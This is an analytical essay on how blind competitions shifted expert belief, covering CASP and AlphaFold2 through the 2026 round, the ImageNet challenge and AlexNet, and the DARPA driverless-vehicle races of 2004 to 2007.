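Moult called the 2020 improvement "just astonishing" in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*. AlQuraishi judged that most attendees at the conference accepted within the week that AlphaFold2 had solved the problem for single protein chains. The people whose research it made obsolete were the closest to unanimous, and opinion was more mixed in more distant fields. AlQuraishi had himself spent years on a rival approach that lost, which makes his agreement more credible than an onlooker's.

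AlQuraishi based his comparison between fields on what he saw on Twitter, which is weak evidence, but the objections there suggest an explanation for the difference. Some outsiders suspected overfitting, whereas specialists knew that the structures had been secret and that the organisers sought out proteins unlike any already known. AlQuraishi himself worried that 2020 had been an easy year, but the organisers had measured the targets' difficulty and found them harder than in the previous few rounds.

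The other groups' results showed more directly that AlphaFold2 hadn't done well just because the targets were easy, since easy targets would have raised everyone's scores. AlphaFold2 gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had done so for about a third. On some proteins the next-best method scored about 20, no better than chance, while AlphaFold2 scored almost 90. Only five of AlphaFold2's 93 predictions scored below 70, and each had an explanation. Two were for structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique often used on floppy proteins that have no single well-defined shape, and three were for parts of larger complexes, which AlphaFold2 wasn't designed to predict.

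The specialists agreed about AlphaFold2 before they knew how it worked. In 2018 DeepMind had given two talks with enough detail for other groups to start reproducing its results. AlQuraishi complained that its 2020 presentation "barely resembled a methods talk". He could gather that AlphaFold2 worked directly from the related sequences, where earlier programs had first reduced them to summary statistics, and that DeepMind had trained the whole system together, so that errors in the final structure could be used to correct every earlier step. He had to guess at much of the rest. Nobody outside the company could inspect or run the program, so the specialists' agreement rested almost entirely on the blind scores. AlQuraishi had written two years earlier that DeepMind's results would have been much less convincing outside CASP. That must have been even more true in 2020, when the claim was larger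 and the company disclosed less.

This is a very clear case of a contest result changing expert belief. Earlier forecasts were pessimistic, the result was far better than they predicted, and the people best able to judge it changed their minds within days. The blind test made this change faster, but biologists would probably have come to the same view a year or two later by using the program.

### What AlphaFold2 solved

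DeepMind, CASP's organisers and AlQuraishi all used the word "solved", and AlQuraishi partly wished that none of them had. The trouble was that journalists and many scientists used "protein folding" for several different problems. He listed five:

- the structure of a single domain, a part of a protein that folds as a unit
- the structure of a whole protein chain
- the structure of a complex of several chains
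- the main shapes that a protein switches between
- the path by which a chain folds

AlphaFold2 had solved a version of the whole-chain problem. AlQuraishi estimated that, given the sequences of related proteins, it could predict the resting shape of an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90% of the time. It did not show how a chain folds, the problem that gave the field its name, but he thought it might well help to answer that question.

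Some critics on Twitter said AlphaFold2 wasn't accurate enough, and one wrote something like "call me when this hits 0.2Å". Counting every atom, half of AlphaFold2's predictions had errors above 2.1 Å, and a chemist designing a drug often needs errors below 1 Å. AlQuraishi replied that many uses in biology need accuracy of only 3 or 4 Å. He also pointed out that a protein's structure in a crystal may differ from its structure in a cell, so the measured structure is an imperfect standard too. In a Twitter poll of biologists that he called very unscientific, around 80% were pretty or very excited by AlphaFold2's accuracy and around 10% were unimpressed.

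Others pointed to the long list of cases that AlphaFold2 could not handle, such as proteins that hold a metal atom. AlQuraishi replied that these had become engineering problems, by which he meant that competent people know what has to be done, even if the work will be long and expensive. A scientific problem, in his sense, may take a year or a century because nobody knows how to solve it. Until 2020 nobody knew whether a solution was within reach. He also counted protein complexes as an engineering problem and, with less confidence, proteins with several shapes, but not the folding process.

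Later rounds allow a partial check. He was largely right about complexes, as accuracy rose sharply in 2022 after groups adapted AlphaFold2 to them. But antibodies bound to their targets remain difficult to predict because the two have not evolved together, so their sequences contain little evidence of where they touch. Results have been worse for proteins with several shapes. The 2024 round had ten such targets, and the assessors counted five partial successes, with only one accurate prediction of a shape nobody had seen before.

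In tests related to drug design, AlphaFold3, which DeepMind released in 2024, placed small molecules with a median error of just over 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues judge about half of its placements accurate enough for a chemist to use. Entrants did badly at predicting how tightly a molecule binds, and they did no better when the organisers gave them the measured structures and let them try again. Even perfect structure prediction would therefore not have been enough for that problem.

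The dispute had mostly subsided by August 2026, when reports emerged that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, Moult listed proteins' changing shapes and their binding to other molecules among problems that "certainly aren't fully solved yet". Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group pioneered methods that AlphaFold built on, said she would have done the same as DeepMind: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" The two statements are compatible because Marks was talking about the problem DeepMind had set itself, while Moult was talking about related problems.

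Moult also said that DeepMind had chosen this problem because it wanted one where it could show clearly, to itself and to the world, whether it had succeeded. AlQuraishi had similarly observed in 2020 that DeepMind likes problems with clear objectives and that protein structure came with a leaderboard every two years. So besides revealing the advance, CASP may have helped to attract the team that made it.

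### The two-year clock, the headlines and the narrowing of methods

AlQuraishi blamed CASP for part of the academics' defeat in 2018. He argued that because the contest had become the accepted test of a method, groups kept their discoveries secret until the results were out, and so learned from one another only once every two years. If discoveries are spread evenly over the cycle, holding each one until the next round delays it by a year on average.

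He gave the example of Xu's and Zhang's programs. Xu's predicted distances, which are more informative than the older yes-or-no contacts that Zhang's used, but it folded the chain with simple software. Zhang's had a much more sophisticated folding program. Combining the two might have rivalled AlphaFold in 2018. But the groups worked separately and largely in secret, so he thought nobody would have seen the combined effect until 2020 if DeepMind had not entered. DeepMind's ten or so researchers could presumably share what they learned all the time.

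The diagnosis is plausible, but it is a guess about something that didn't happen, and Xu did post his preprint before the results. As a remedy, AlQuraishi proposed keeping CASP as the gold standard and letting groups publish between rounds on carefully separated test sets. A continuous blind test called CAMEO already existed, but he found its targets often too easy. After 2020 he also advised academics to publish between rounds so that DeepMind's publicity would not bury their work.

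Publicity had already distorted how outsiders saw the contest. According to AlQuraishi, the gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large in absolute terms as the one in 2018, and arguably harder to achieve from a lower starting point. It produced few if any headlines, so someone who followed the field through newspapers would have concluded that progress began when a famous company arrived, and would have missed the trend that made the 2018 result roughly predictable.

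CASP's entry rules can also put unusual methods at a disadvantage. AlQuraishi's program for the 2018 round produced chains with physically impossible angles between neighbouring atoms, though their overall shapes could be quite good. CASP's automatic checks rejected all his first submissions. He repaired the angles with standard software, and CASP then accepted most of the predictions, but the repairs changed their accuracy. He doubted that this was the main reason he placed poorly, since his method used less evolutionary information than its rivals.

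After 2020 the larger worry was that everyone would adopt the same method. AlQuraishi argued that if the work had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would have published different ideas, some useful for other problems. Once a problem has been solved, it is hard to publish another solution. By 2024 most entrants were building on AlphaFold. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that the top groups did significantly better than AlphaFold's default settings. It attributed this to better-chosen input sequences, to modelling parts of a protein separately, and to generating huge numbers of predictions and picking among them. One team supplied the other entrants with about 8,000 candidate structures for many of the targets. All these techniques refine one approach, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues concede that no group has left AlphaFold "in the dust".

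### The plateau of 2024 and the round of 2026

Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that things "seem to have stalled" in the 2024 round. For single proteins, as they argue, this mostly reflects the limits of experimental measurement. The remaining weak predictions are mainly for large proteins. Of the 21 cases in which the best prediction scored below 90, only three came from proteins of fewer than 500 amino acids. In several other cases, the predictions helped experimentalists find small errors in their own measurements.

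Methods for predicting RNA structure, by contrast, are poor. CASP had 42 RNA targets in 2024, and almost every prediction was inaccurate unless someone had already measured a related structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely cause is a shortage of examples to learn from, since the public archive released only 116 RNA-only structures that year. In 2020 AlQuraishi wrote that he wouldn't bet on scarce data holding back the prediction of protein complexes, but for RNA, at least, data seems to matter a great deal.

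The organisers designed the 2026 round around such failures. They gave immune complexes, such as antibodies bound to their targets, a separate category. They asked experimentalists for large proteins, membrane proteins and proteins with few known relatives. They also released complexes at first without saying how many copies of each chain they contained, because researchers outside a contest often don't know this. Entrants also moved beyond predicting the structures of single protein chains, the task for which CASP began. Part-way through the season, 103 groups had submitted predictions for RNA, compared with 99 for single protein chains.

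The results were presented at the conference in Rome, which began on 30 November 2026. Mao and Yang report that the team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in categories including single proteins, immune complexes and the number of copies of each chain. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their candidate structures, much as the leading groups did in 2024. The supercomputing centre itself announced the team's places, giving ranks but no accuracy scores. The ranks are fair evidence that the team beat its rivals on immune complexes, but they don't show whether anyone can now predict them well. Judging that requires the assessors' analysis, and the organisers' overview of the 2024 round appeared only in November 2025, about eleven months after that round's conference. Winners can announce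 their places within a day, so outsiders tend to hear who won long before they can read how good the predictions were.

A lack of money has been a more immediate threat to the contest than saturation. Its NIH grant provided $638,990 in the 2024 fiscal year, and the project period ended on 31 May 2025. US funding then lapsed, after which Google DeepMind, a past contestant, made a gift. CASP also lists John Jumper, who shared a 2024 Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, on its scientific advisory board. He announced in June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic.

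A sponsor would find it hard to influence the scores, because dozens of independent laboratories supply the experimental structures used for scoring, and the assessors may not compete in the part they judge. The choice of categories would be easier to influence. Every two years the organisers decide which failures to test publicly, and a company that sells or gives away prediction software has an interest in that decision. The categories for 2026 show no sign of favouritism, since the organisers chose them largely to test the weaknesses of AlphaFold and the methods built on it.

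## ImageNet: the image recognition contest of 2010 to 2017

The organisers of the ImageNet challenge supplied both a test and training data, which consisted of 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 kinds of object. CASP's organisers supply only a test, and entrants learn from a public archive of measured structures. The ImageNet contest could therefore affect beliefs both by making a surprising result public, as it did in 2012, and by providing data that helped make that result possible.

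### The task and the yearly rounds

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building ImageNet in 2007 because she thought vision programs needed far more examples. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, her team calculated that students would take more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. Workers hired through Amazon's crowdsourcing site did it in two years. The 2009 paper introducing the collection got only a poster presentation at the field's main conference, and Li started the contest to attract more interest.

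Li (2010) wrote in *Announcing the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC2010)* that the goal was to find out how well algorithms recognise objects at large scale, "with an eye toward image search and auto-annotation". The field's established contest, PASCAL VOC, had only 20 categories, and the first ImageNet round ran alongside it as a "taster competition". Li's announcement offered entrants ready-made descriptors (numerical summaries of image patches, the usual starting point for vision systems at the time) and didn't mention neural networks.

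Contestants received the test photographs without labels and could make five guesses for each. Their main score was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one official label but could show several objects, such as a dog on a sofa, and a system that named the unlabelled object first had not made a mistake. In the first two rounds they also used a score that penalised a wrong guess less if its meaning was close to the right answer, but they dropped it in 2012.

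The winning errors below come from the contest's results pages and the slides Park and colleagues presented at the end of the contest. Where a winner also submitted an entry with extra training data, that entry's error is in brackets.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | NEC, Illinois and Rutgers |
| 2011 | 26% | Xerox Research Centre Europe |
| 2012 | 16.4% (15.3%) | University of Toronto |
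| 2013 | 11.7% (11.2%) | Clarifai, a start-up company |
| 2014 | 7% | Google |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Microsoft |
| 2016 | 3.0% | A research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security |
| 2017 | 2.25% | Momenta, a driverless car company, and Oxford |

Systems with hand-designed features won the first two rounds, and convolutional networks won all the others.

### What vision researchers believed before October 2012

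Hand-designed features are formulas that researchers devise to pick out what they think matters in a picture. One common kind records the directions of the edges in each small patch. A program computes thousands of these, combines them into one long list of numbers for the whole picture, and passes the list to a fairly simple statistical classifier. In a side contest on dog breeds in 2012, a team from Jena located dogs' heads by searching for three circles arranged in a triangle, for the eyes and nose, but warned that this didn't work on dark fur.

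Most vision researchers thought that recognising objects required this kind of careful design, according to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue. They recall that in the year they won, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks two decades earlier. The stated reason was that the paper used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. As winners of the contest, the three had some reason to exaggerate how wrong other researchers had been.

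Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at Berkeley, is a better witness because he was on the losing side. He wrote in 2017 that he had been one of the sceptics, and that mainstream researchers hadn't expected neural networks to compete with their hand-designed features. He remembered telling Geoffrey Hinton, the senior member of the Toronto team, that convincing them would take results on the real-world datasets that vision researchers themselves used. They regarded MNIST and similar collections of tiny images as toys. Malik likes to think that this conversation helped inspire the Toronto entry.

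Experts rarely say beforehand which result would change their minds. Malik did, if he correctly remembered a conversation from at least five years earlier, and this makes it harder to dismiss his later change of view as following fashion.

The 2012 entries fit what both sides later remembered. In the results published by ImageNet (2012), every team but Toronto, six of the seven, describes a system built on hand-designed features. This doesn't prove that the six thought networks were worse, because some may have lacked the equipment or software to train a large one.

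### What AlexNet did

The Toronto entry competed under the name SuperVision, but most people now call it AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. It worked from raw pixels in four steps:

1. The program shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels.
2. Five convolutional layers processed the picture. The first slid 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, across it and recorded how strongly each filter matched at each place. Every later layer did the same to the output of the layer before, so it could respond to larger and more complicated patterns.
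3. Three more layers combined these responses into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories, and the five most probable became the guesses.
4. During training, the program compared the probabilities with the correct label, worked backwards to find how much each connection had contributed to the error, and adjusted the connections slightly. It went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, which took five or six days on two graphics processors made for video games.

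Nobody specified which features the filters should detect. After training, many filters in the first layer responded to edges at particular angles, much like the features researchers had been designing by hand. Others responded to blobs of colour.

The network had 60 million adjustable numbers, enough to memorise many of its training pictures instead of learning what they had in common. To prevent this, the Toronto team trained it on random crops and mirror images, so that exactly the same image seldom appeared twice. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each step, so that no unit can depend on particular others. To speed up training, they had each unit output max(0, x), where x is its total input, instead of a value from a smooth curve that levels off. In a small trial, a network with this change reached the same accuracy six times as quickly.

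The team's best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, and the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. This famous comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures. Five networks trained only on the contest's data had a combined error of 16.4%, and one such network alone had 18.2%. A single network therefore accounts for 8 points of the 10.9-point lead, even though the Tokyo entry also combined several classifiers.

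Oxford came third with 27.0%, and a team including Xerox, the previous year's winner, had 27.1%. The strongest groups using hand-designed features were within a percentage point of one another, and none did better than the 2011 winner had on a slightly different set of categories. The organisers' later analysis, published by ImageNet (2013), found that AlexNet had beaten the Tokyo entry in nearly every category, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones.

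### From Florence to general adoption

Entries closed on 30 September 2012, according to the timetable ImageNet (2012) kept at the time. The organisers sent preliminary results to participants on 8 October, held the workshop in Florence on the 12th and released the full results the next day. The competing teams and Li had therefore known the result for four days by the time of the workshop, although later accounts describe the workshop as when the result was revealed. Li had planned to stay at home in California with her baby, but flew to Italy when she saw the result.

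Krizhevsky spoke last of the three invited teams, to a packed room. LeCun stood up afterwards and called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", according to the journalist Cade Metz, whom Understanding AI quotes. LeCun had worked on such networks for more than twenty years, so his praise is not evidence that sceptics had changed their minds.

Malik, who was also there, remembered that everyone was impressed but disagreed about how general the result was. Some doubted that success at naming the object in a picture would carry over to object detection, which means finding every object in a scene and drawing a box around each. Others wondered whether the result was fragile and whether other groups could repeat it. There was also a theoretical worry that training, which improves a network in small steps, can get stuck where no small step helps, and nobody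 could guarantee that the resulting solution would be good.

The contest had already produced some evidence about detection. AlexNet also won a task that required a box around the labelled object, with 33.5% error against Oxford's 50.0%. That task was easier than detection, because every picture was known to contain at least one object from the list and an entrant had to find only the labelled kind.

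Within months, before these doubts were settled, Google paid $44 million for a company that Hinton had formed with his two students, Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Google was not necessarily more convinced than the academics. A company of its size could afford the purchase even if it thought success unlikely, whereas a researcher who changed methods risked years of work.

The 2013 contest gave much better evidence on whether other teams could replicate AlexNet's results. In ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (November 2013), at least 12 of the 18 classification teams reported using convolutional networks. A Berkeley team had copied AlexNet closely and got an error rate of 19.2% with one network, compared with the original's 18.2%. The team attributed the difference to a step it had left out, and it released its code publicly.

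Two groups had tried both methods. Oxford had an error rate of 23.1% with a system based on hand-designed features and 17.7% with a single convolutional network. The National University of Singapore had 22.4% with the traditional method and 15.0% with six networks. A sceptic could have attributed the gap in 2012 to an unusually able team, but these gaps were harder to explain that way because the same people had built both systems.

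The Tokyo group kept its hand-designed features. Its error fell by nearly two points from the year before, to 24.4%, but the group dropped from second place to 14th.

The networks were hard to train, however. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the French company Orange used one and got an error rate of 25.2%, slightly worse than Tokyo's. A team from St Petersburg changed the last layer of its network and got 99.5%, the error rate expected from picking five of the 1,000 categories at random. Malik later described training as an art, but one that students and company engineers could master.

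The sceptics' doubts about detection still looked reasonable in November 2013. ImageNet had just added a detection task, scored by mean average precision, which rises towards 100% as a system finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The University of Amsterdam won with 22.6%. New York University had the best entry that relied on a convolutional network alone. It scored 19.4%, just behind a 19.6% entry that used only hand-designed features. Toronto's networks scored 11.5%.

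In the same month, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013), which Malik coauthored, showed how to make the networks work for detection. The system, R-CNN, used an older vision technique to propose regions that might contain an object. A network trained on ImageNet's classification pictures then turned each region into a list of numbers, and a classifier used these numbers to identify what the region showed. R-CNN gave the best results yet on PASCAL VOC, a real-world dataset of the kind Malik had told Hinton to use.

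The winning detection score at ImageNet nearly doubled in 2014, to 44%. Google's winning system was a set of networks first trained on the classification pictures. By then almost all the leading entrants used convolutional networks for every task.

Malik judged that the evidence had become clear "within a year or two", and these dates support his judgment. The 2012 contest led researchers to ask whether neural networks were the better approach to vision, and follow-up work answered the question. The results presented in Florence left little doubt that AlexNet was best at naming the object in a photograph. R-CNN and the detection results of 2014 then showed that success at this task was relevant to vision more generally.

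### What the single-event story leaves out

Deep learning had successes before the 2012 contest, but people often describe that contest as its start and largely leave out the earlier work. By 2011, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland were training convolutional networks on graphics processors. One of their systems won a contest that year in recognising German traffic signs, and another misread fewer than 0.3% of MNIST's digits. The Toronto team cited their work and compared AlexNet's design with theirs. Hinton's own group had used graphics processors to train a speech recognition network in 2009, and the results were good enough to surprise him.

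These successes seem to have persuaded few vision researchers, which fits Malik's remark about toy datasets. Apparently, a contest result could persuade them only if it came from a task the field already respected.

AlexNet was also less new than the size of its win suggests. Understanding AI compares it with a document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998, which had a broadly similar design and seven layers to AlexNet's eight. LeCun's network had 60,000 adjustable numbers, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. In the 1990s no computer could have trained a network of AlexNet's size in a reasonable time, and nobody had enough labelled pictures to train it.

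So the sceptics were largely right about the networks that anyone could train around 2000, but they wrongly expected the weakness to last as data and computing power grew. The change of belief therefore looks more like a late response to new conditions than the correction of a long-standing error.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call the dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Anyone could use it without a contest, and the three of them did. On a larger set of 10,184 ImageNet categories, where they chose the split between training and test pictures themselves, their network had a top-5 error of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published result. That gap is wider than the one in the contest, so strong evidence for their method would have existed in 2012 even if Li had released only the pictures. But sceptics would have had to trust the inventors' own comparison, and rival groups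 would not have heard about it together in the same room. The contest probably brought the change forward, though perhaps not by long.

### The comparison with a human and the end of the contest

By 2014 the winning error was low enough for people to ask how it compared with a person's. Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student in the Stanford laboratory that ran the contest, took the test himself to find out, and described the attempt in *What I learned competing against a convnet* (Karpathy, 2014). He practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 from the test set, using a screen that showed examples of all 1,000 categories. His top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for Google's winning network on the same pictures. A second person, who practised less and labelled only 258 pictures, had an error of about 12%.

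One diligent student's error rate of 5.1% became known as human performance, and when the winning error fell to 3.6% in 2015, many people concluded that computers now recognised objects better than humans. Karpathy objected to this reading in a 2015 update to his post. He argued that human accuracy isn't a single number, because people make fewer errors if they put in more effort, and he thought the lowest achievable error was about 2%.

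The contest also tested skills that have little to do with seeing. About 120 of the categories were dog breeds, and most people can see a dog clearly without knowing its breed. More than a third of Karpathy's errors came from such fine distinctions, and about a quarter from not realising that the right category was on the list. The result supports the claim that by 2015 the best networks were better than a well-prepared person at this test, but it doesn't show that they could see as well as people do.

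If Karpathy's 2% figure is roughly right, the 2017 winner's error rate of 2.25% left almost no room for improvement in classification. The test could still separate the top systems, since the winner's lead of 0.23 percentage points over the next team was several times the standard error on 100,000 pictures. But differences that small amounted to a few hundred photographs, many of them probably ambiguous, and were weak evidence of which method was better at vision.

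Saturation can't be the whole reason the contest ended, because other tasks still had much room for improvement. The best detection score rose from 66% to 73% in the final year, and the best score for tracking objects through video was only 64%. The organisers had also become interested in other problems. They asked the invited speakers at the closing workshop in July 2017, including Malik, to discuss what remained to be done, "from cognitive vision, to robot vision, and beyond".

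## The DARPA Grand Challenges: driverless vehicle races, 2004 to 2007

DARPA's races had a finish line, so even someone who knew nothing about robotics could tell whether a vehicle had driven the whole course by itself. In CASP and ImageNet, entrants get a score, and someone has to decide what score is good enough. The races therefore showed very clearly whether driverless vehicles were possible, but they gave much less evidence about when people would be able to use one.

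### The purpose and the rules

In its defence law for fiscal year 2001, Congress set the US armed forces the goal of making a third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. But according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, more than a decade of military-funded research had produced only a few slow, clumsy prototypes by 2002. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) reported that Larry Jackel, a DARPA programme manager, found the best vehicles could get through woods and thick grass but would not cross shallow puddles or tall weeds.

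DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, hoped a race would bring new people to the problem, and said it didn't matter whether anyone finished the course. He estimated that the first race cost the agency about $13 million, including the prize, and that the teams' own work was worth at least four or five times as much.

In the desert races, each vehicle had ten hours to cover the course with nobody on board and no remote control. DARPA kept the route secret until shortly before the start, then gave every team a computer file of points along it, with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. In 2005 the file listed 2,935 points, one every 237 feet on average. The vehicles were given their route across the desert, so their task was to stay on drivable ground inside the corridor and avoid obstacles.

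The secret route served the same purpose as a hidden test set. DARPA closed the area around it ten weeks before the 2005 race so that nobody could practise there. The Red Team, from Carnegie Mellon University, had already driven nearly 3,000 miles in the Mojave Desert to map the tracks. When the route file arrived, 13 team members adjusted the route by hand before the start.

The third race, the Urban Challenge of 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air force base. The vehicles had to merge, park and cross four-way intersections in traffic with each other and with cars driven by people. Judges deducted points when a vehicle broke California's traffic laws.

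### The results

The figures below come mainly from DARPA (2006), a report to Congress on the second race, and DARPA (2014), a ten-year retrospective.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that applied | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets |
| Vehicles that finished | 0 | 5 | 6 |
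| Best result | Carnegie Mellon, 7.4 miles | Stanford, 6 hours 53 minutes | Carnegie Mellon, just over 4 hours |

In 2004, six of the 15 finalists went nowhere and another five stopped within two miles, according to The New Atlantis. Some of the failures had little to do with artificial intelligence. One team had limited its pickup truck to half throttle, and it stalled on a hill after 5.2 miles. The Red Team's Hummer knocked off its front sensors, strayed from the track and got stuck on a rock, where its spinning tyres tore and caught fire.

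Nineteen months later, Stanford University's Stanley won at an average of 19.1 mph, about 11 minutes ahead of the Red Team's Hummer. Four vehicles finished within the time limit. A fifth, a military truck called TerraMax, sat in the desert overnight with its engine running and finished the next day.

In the 2007 race, the entries from MIT and Cornell collided, and the judges removed TerraMax after it nearly drove into a building. But six vehicles completed the course in traffic.

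### What changed in 19 months

DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the course. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) explains that the Stanford team therefore treated the race as a software problem, and describes three improvements that mattered greatly.

One improvement was in recognising obstacles. Five lasers on Stanley's roof scanned the ground ahead, and the software looked for points close together but at very different heights. But at 30 metres, an error of half a degree in the vehicle's estimate of its own tilt moves a point up or down by about 26 centimetres, enough to make a flat road register as an obstacle. With a height threshold of 15 centimetres, the software wrongly classified 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles.

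The team noticed that these errors grew with the time between two laser readings, because the tilt estimate drifts. They replaced the fixed threshold with a probability:

mark an obstacle if P(|z₁ − z₂| > δ) > α

Here z₁ and z₂ are the heights of the two points, δ is the threshold height difference and α is how probable a difference above that threshold must be. The software treated the variance of the error as proportional to the time between the readings. A large height difference between two nearly simultaneous readings therefore counted as a rock, while the same difference between readings further apart in time might not.

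To choose δ, α and the other settings, the team had a person drive the car over safe ground, and the software treated everything under the wheels as drivable. On separate test data, the software mistook 12.6% of drivable ground for obstacles before this tuning and 0.002% after it. The share of ground beside the road that it marked as obstacles hardly changed, so the software had not simply become less sensitive to obstacles.

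Stanley also learned to recognise road by its colour. The lasers detected obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for 25 mph, but the team expected to need 35 mph. So the software took a patch of road that the lasers had just found safe, learned its colours, and used a camera to look for the same colours up to 70 metres ahead. It could adapt to a new surface in less than a second. Stanley used this method only to decide when it could drive fast. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without it the car would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes and might have lost.

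The third improvement was reliability, which came from months of testing in the desert. In December 2004 Stanley averaged about one mile before a person had to take over. By July 2005 that had risen to 20 miles, and Stanley covered the last 418 miles before the qualifying trials without a failure.

These figures help to explain why progress looked so sudden. If failures happen at random, m miles apart on average, the chance of driving d miles without one is

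e^(−d/m)

With a failure every 20 miles, Stanley would have had about a 1 in 700 chance of completing the 132-mile course. With one every 200 miles, the chance would have been slightly better than even. A vehicle can therefore become 20 times as reliable and still almost certainly fail to finish, but a further tenfold improvement makes it more likely than not to finish. The test logs recorded months of improvement, but someone who saw only the races would have seen a complete failure followed by a success.

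### Was the second course easier?

The 2005 course was ten miles shorter than the 2004 course and began more gently, on a dry lake bed. Its hardest stretch, Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain road with a sheer drop on one side, came at the end. In 2004 the steep slopes started after about five miles, so comparing the distances driven in the two years exaggerates the improvement for vehicles that failed early in 2005.

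But most of the 2004 vehicles never reached the steep slopes. The results of eight teams that entered both races, from Route Fifty and DARPA's report to Congress, suggest that the vehicles themselves had improved:

| Team | Distance in 2004 | Distance in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 7.4 miles | 132 miles |
| TerraMax | 1.2 miles | 132 miles |
| ENSCO | A few hundred yards | 81 miles |
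| Axion Racing | A few feet | 66 miles |
| Virginia Tech | 0 | 44 miles |
| Golem Group | 5.2 miles | 22 miles |
| CajunBot | 20 yards | 17 miles |
| Caltech | About 1 mile | 8 miles |

DARPA had also become stricter about which teams it admitted. In 2004 the qualifying runs were mostly a safety check. For 2005 its staff watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams to see their vehicles drive a 200-metre obstacle course, and put 43 of them through eight days of trials at a speedway. This raised the average result by keeping out vehicles that would have failed at the start, but it can't explain why the best vehicles did so much better. The Red Team's Hummer, Sandstorm, travelled 7.4 miles in the 2004 race and finished second in 2005.

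Better preparation seems to explain most of the gain, but nobody can say exactly how much came from the easier start, because no vehicle raced on both courses in the same condition. The finishers did more than follow a list of points at Beer Bottle Pass, where Thrun and colleagues think that driving 66 centimetres further to the left would have been fatal in many places.

Machine learning's contribution is harder to judge. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, believe that it played little or no part in 2004, and note that Stanford used it for part of its software in 2005. DARPA told Congress that "the success of the learning-based approach" would influence other fields. The 2005 race was good evidence that learning helped, but the Red Team, with its maps and 13 route editors, finished only 11 minutes behind Stanford, so the result does little to show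 that learning was necessary.

### What people believed before and after

The first verdicts on the 2004 race were harsh. BATTLESPACE Updates' *DARPA's GRAND CHALLENGE* (2004) said the race "demonstrates immaturity of robot technology", and Scientific American ran the headline *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge*. By December, the same magazine was calling the race "a resounding success" because it had drawn in so many people. Both the early criticism of the vehicles and the later praise for the effort were reasonable.

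Engineers did not take the failure as proof that the task was impossible. Applications for the second race rose by 84% to 195, and 160 of them came from new teams, although DARPA had also doubled the prize, which may have attracted some of them. Three days after the 2004 race, the blog post *Robots are unable to meet DARPA's Grand Challenge* (2004) predicted that robots would improve as steadily as chess computers had, and would drive trucks better than people "in 15 years or so".

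The best-known sceptical statement of that year came from the economists Levy and Murnane (2004), who used driving in *The New Division of Labor* as an example of work that would be hard for computers. In the passage, which the blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quotes, a driver turning left across traffic has to take in oncoming cars, lights, shop fronts and a policeman, and judge which are hazards. Levy and Murnane thought that putting this knowledge into software was "at present enormously difficult" except in highly structured situations.

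Levy and Murnane accurately described the technology of 2004, but people often cite their description as a failed prediction. The economist Daniel Susskind makes a similar complaint about a 2003 paper by David Autor, Levy and Murnane, pointing out that "a type of driverless car appeared two years later". That car had never met oncoming traffic. It followed a corridor through an empty desert, which is close to the structured kind of situation that Levy and Murnane had made an exception for. The 2007 race was a better test of their example because it had junctions and human drivers. They had also written that the boundary between human and computer work moves as computer scientists extend what computers can do. Readers who took their description as a forecast for the following decades were misled.

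The 2005 result surprised people who knew the field. Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder* (2006) reports that "some veteran roboticists" had expected the challenge to remain unmet for years. It doesn't name them, so this is weaker evidence than Mohammed AlQuraishi's published forecasts about protein structure. DARPA also told Congress that the race had "changed thinking" about driverless vehicles, but it was accounting for $9.8 million of public money when it said so.

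Hiring is better evidence. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, later started Google's driverless car project. He began by picking the best people from the races, according to a New Yorker article quoted in *Burkhard Bilder's brilliant New Yorker essay on driverless cars* (2013). Chris Urmson, who had led Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, developed the software, Anthony Levandowski took charge of the hardware, and Mike Montemerlo took charge of the digital maps.

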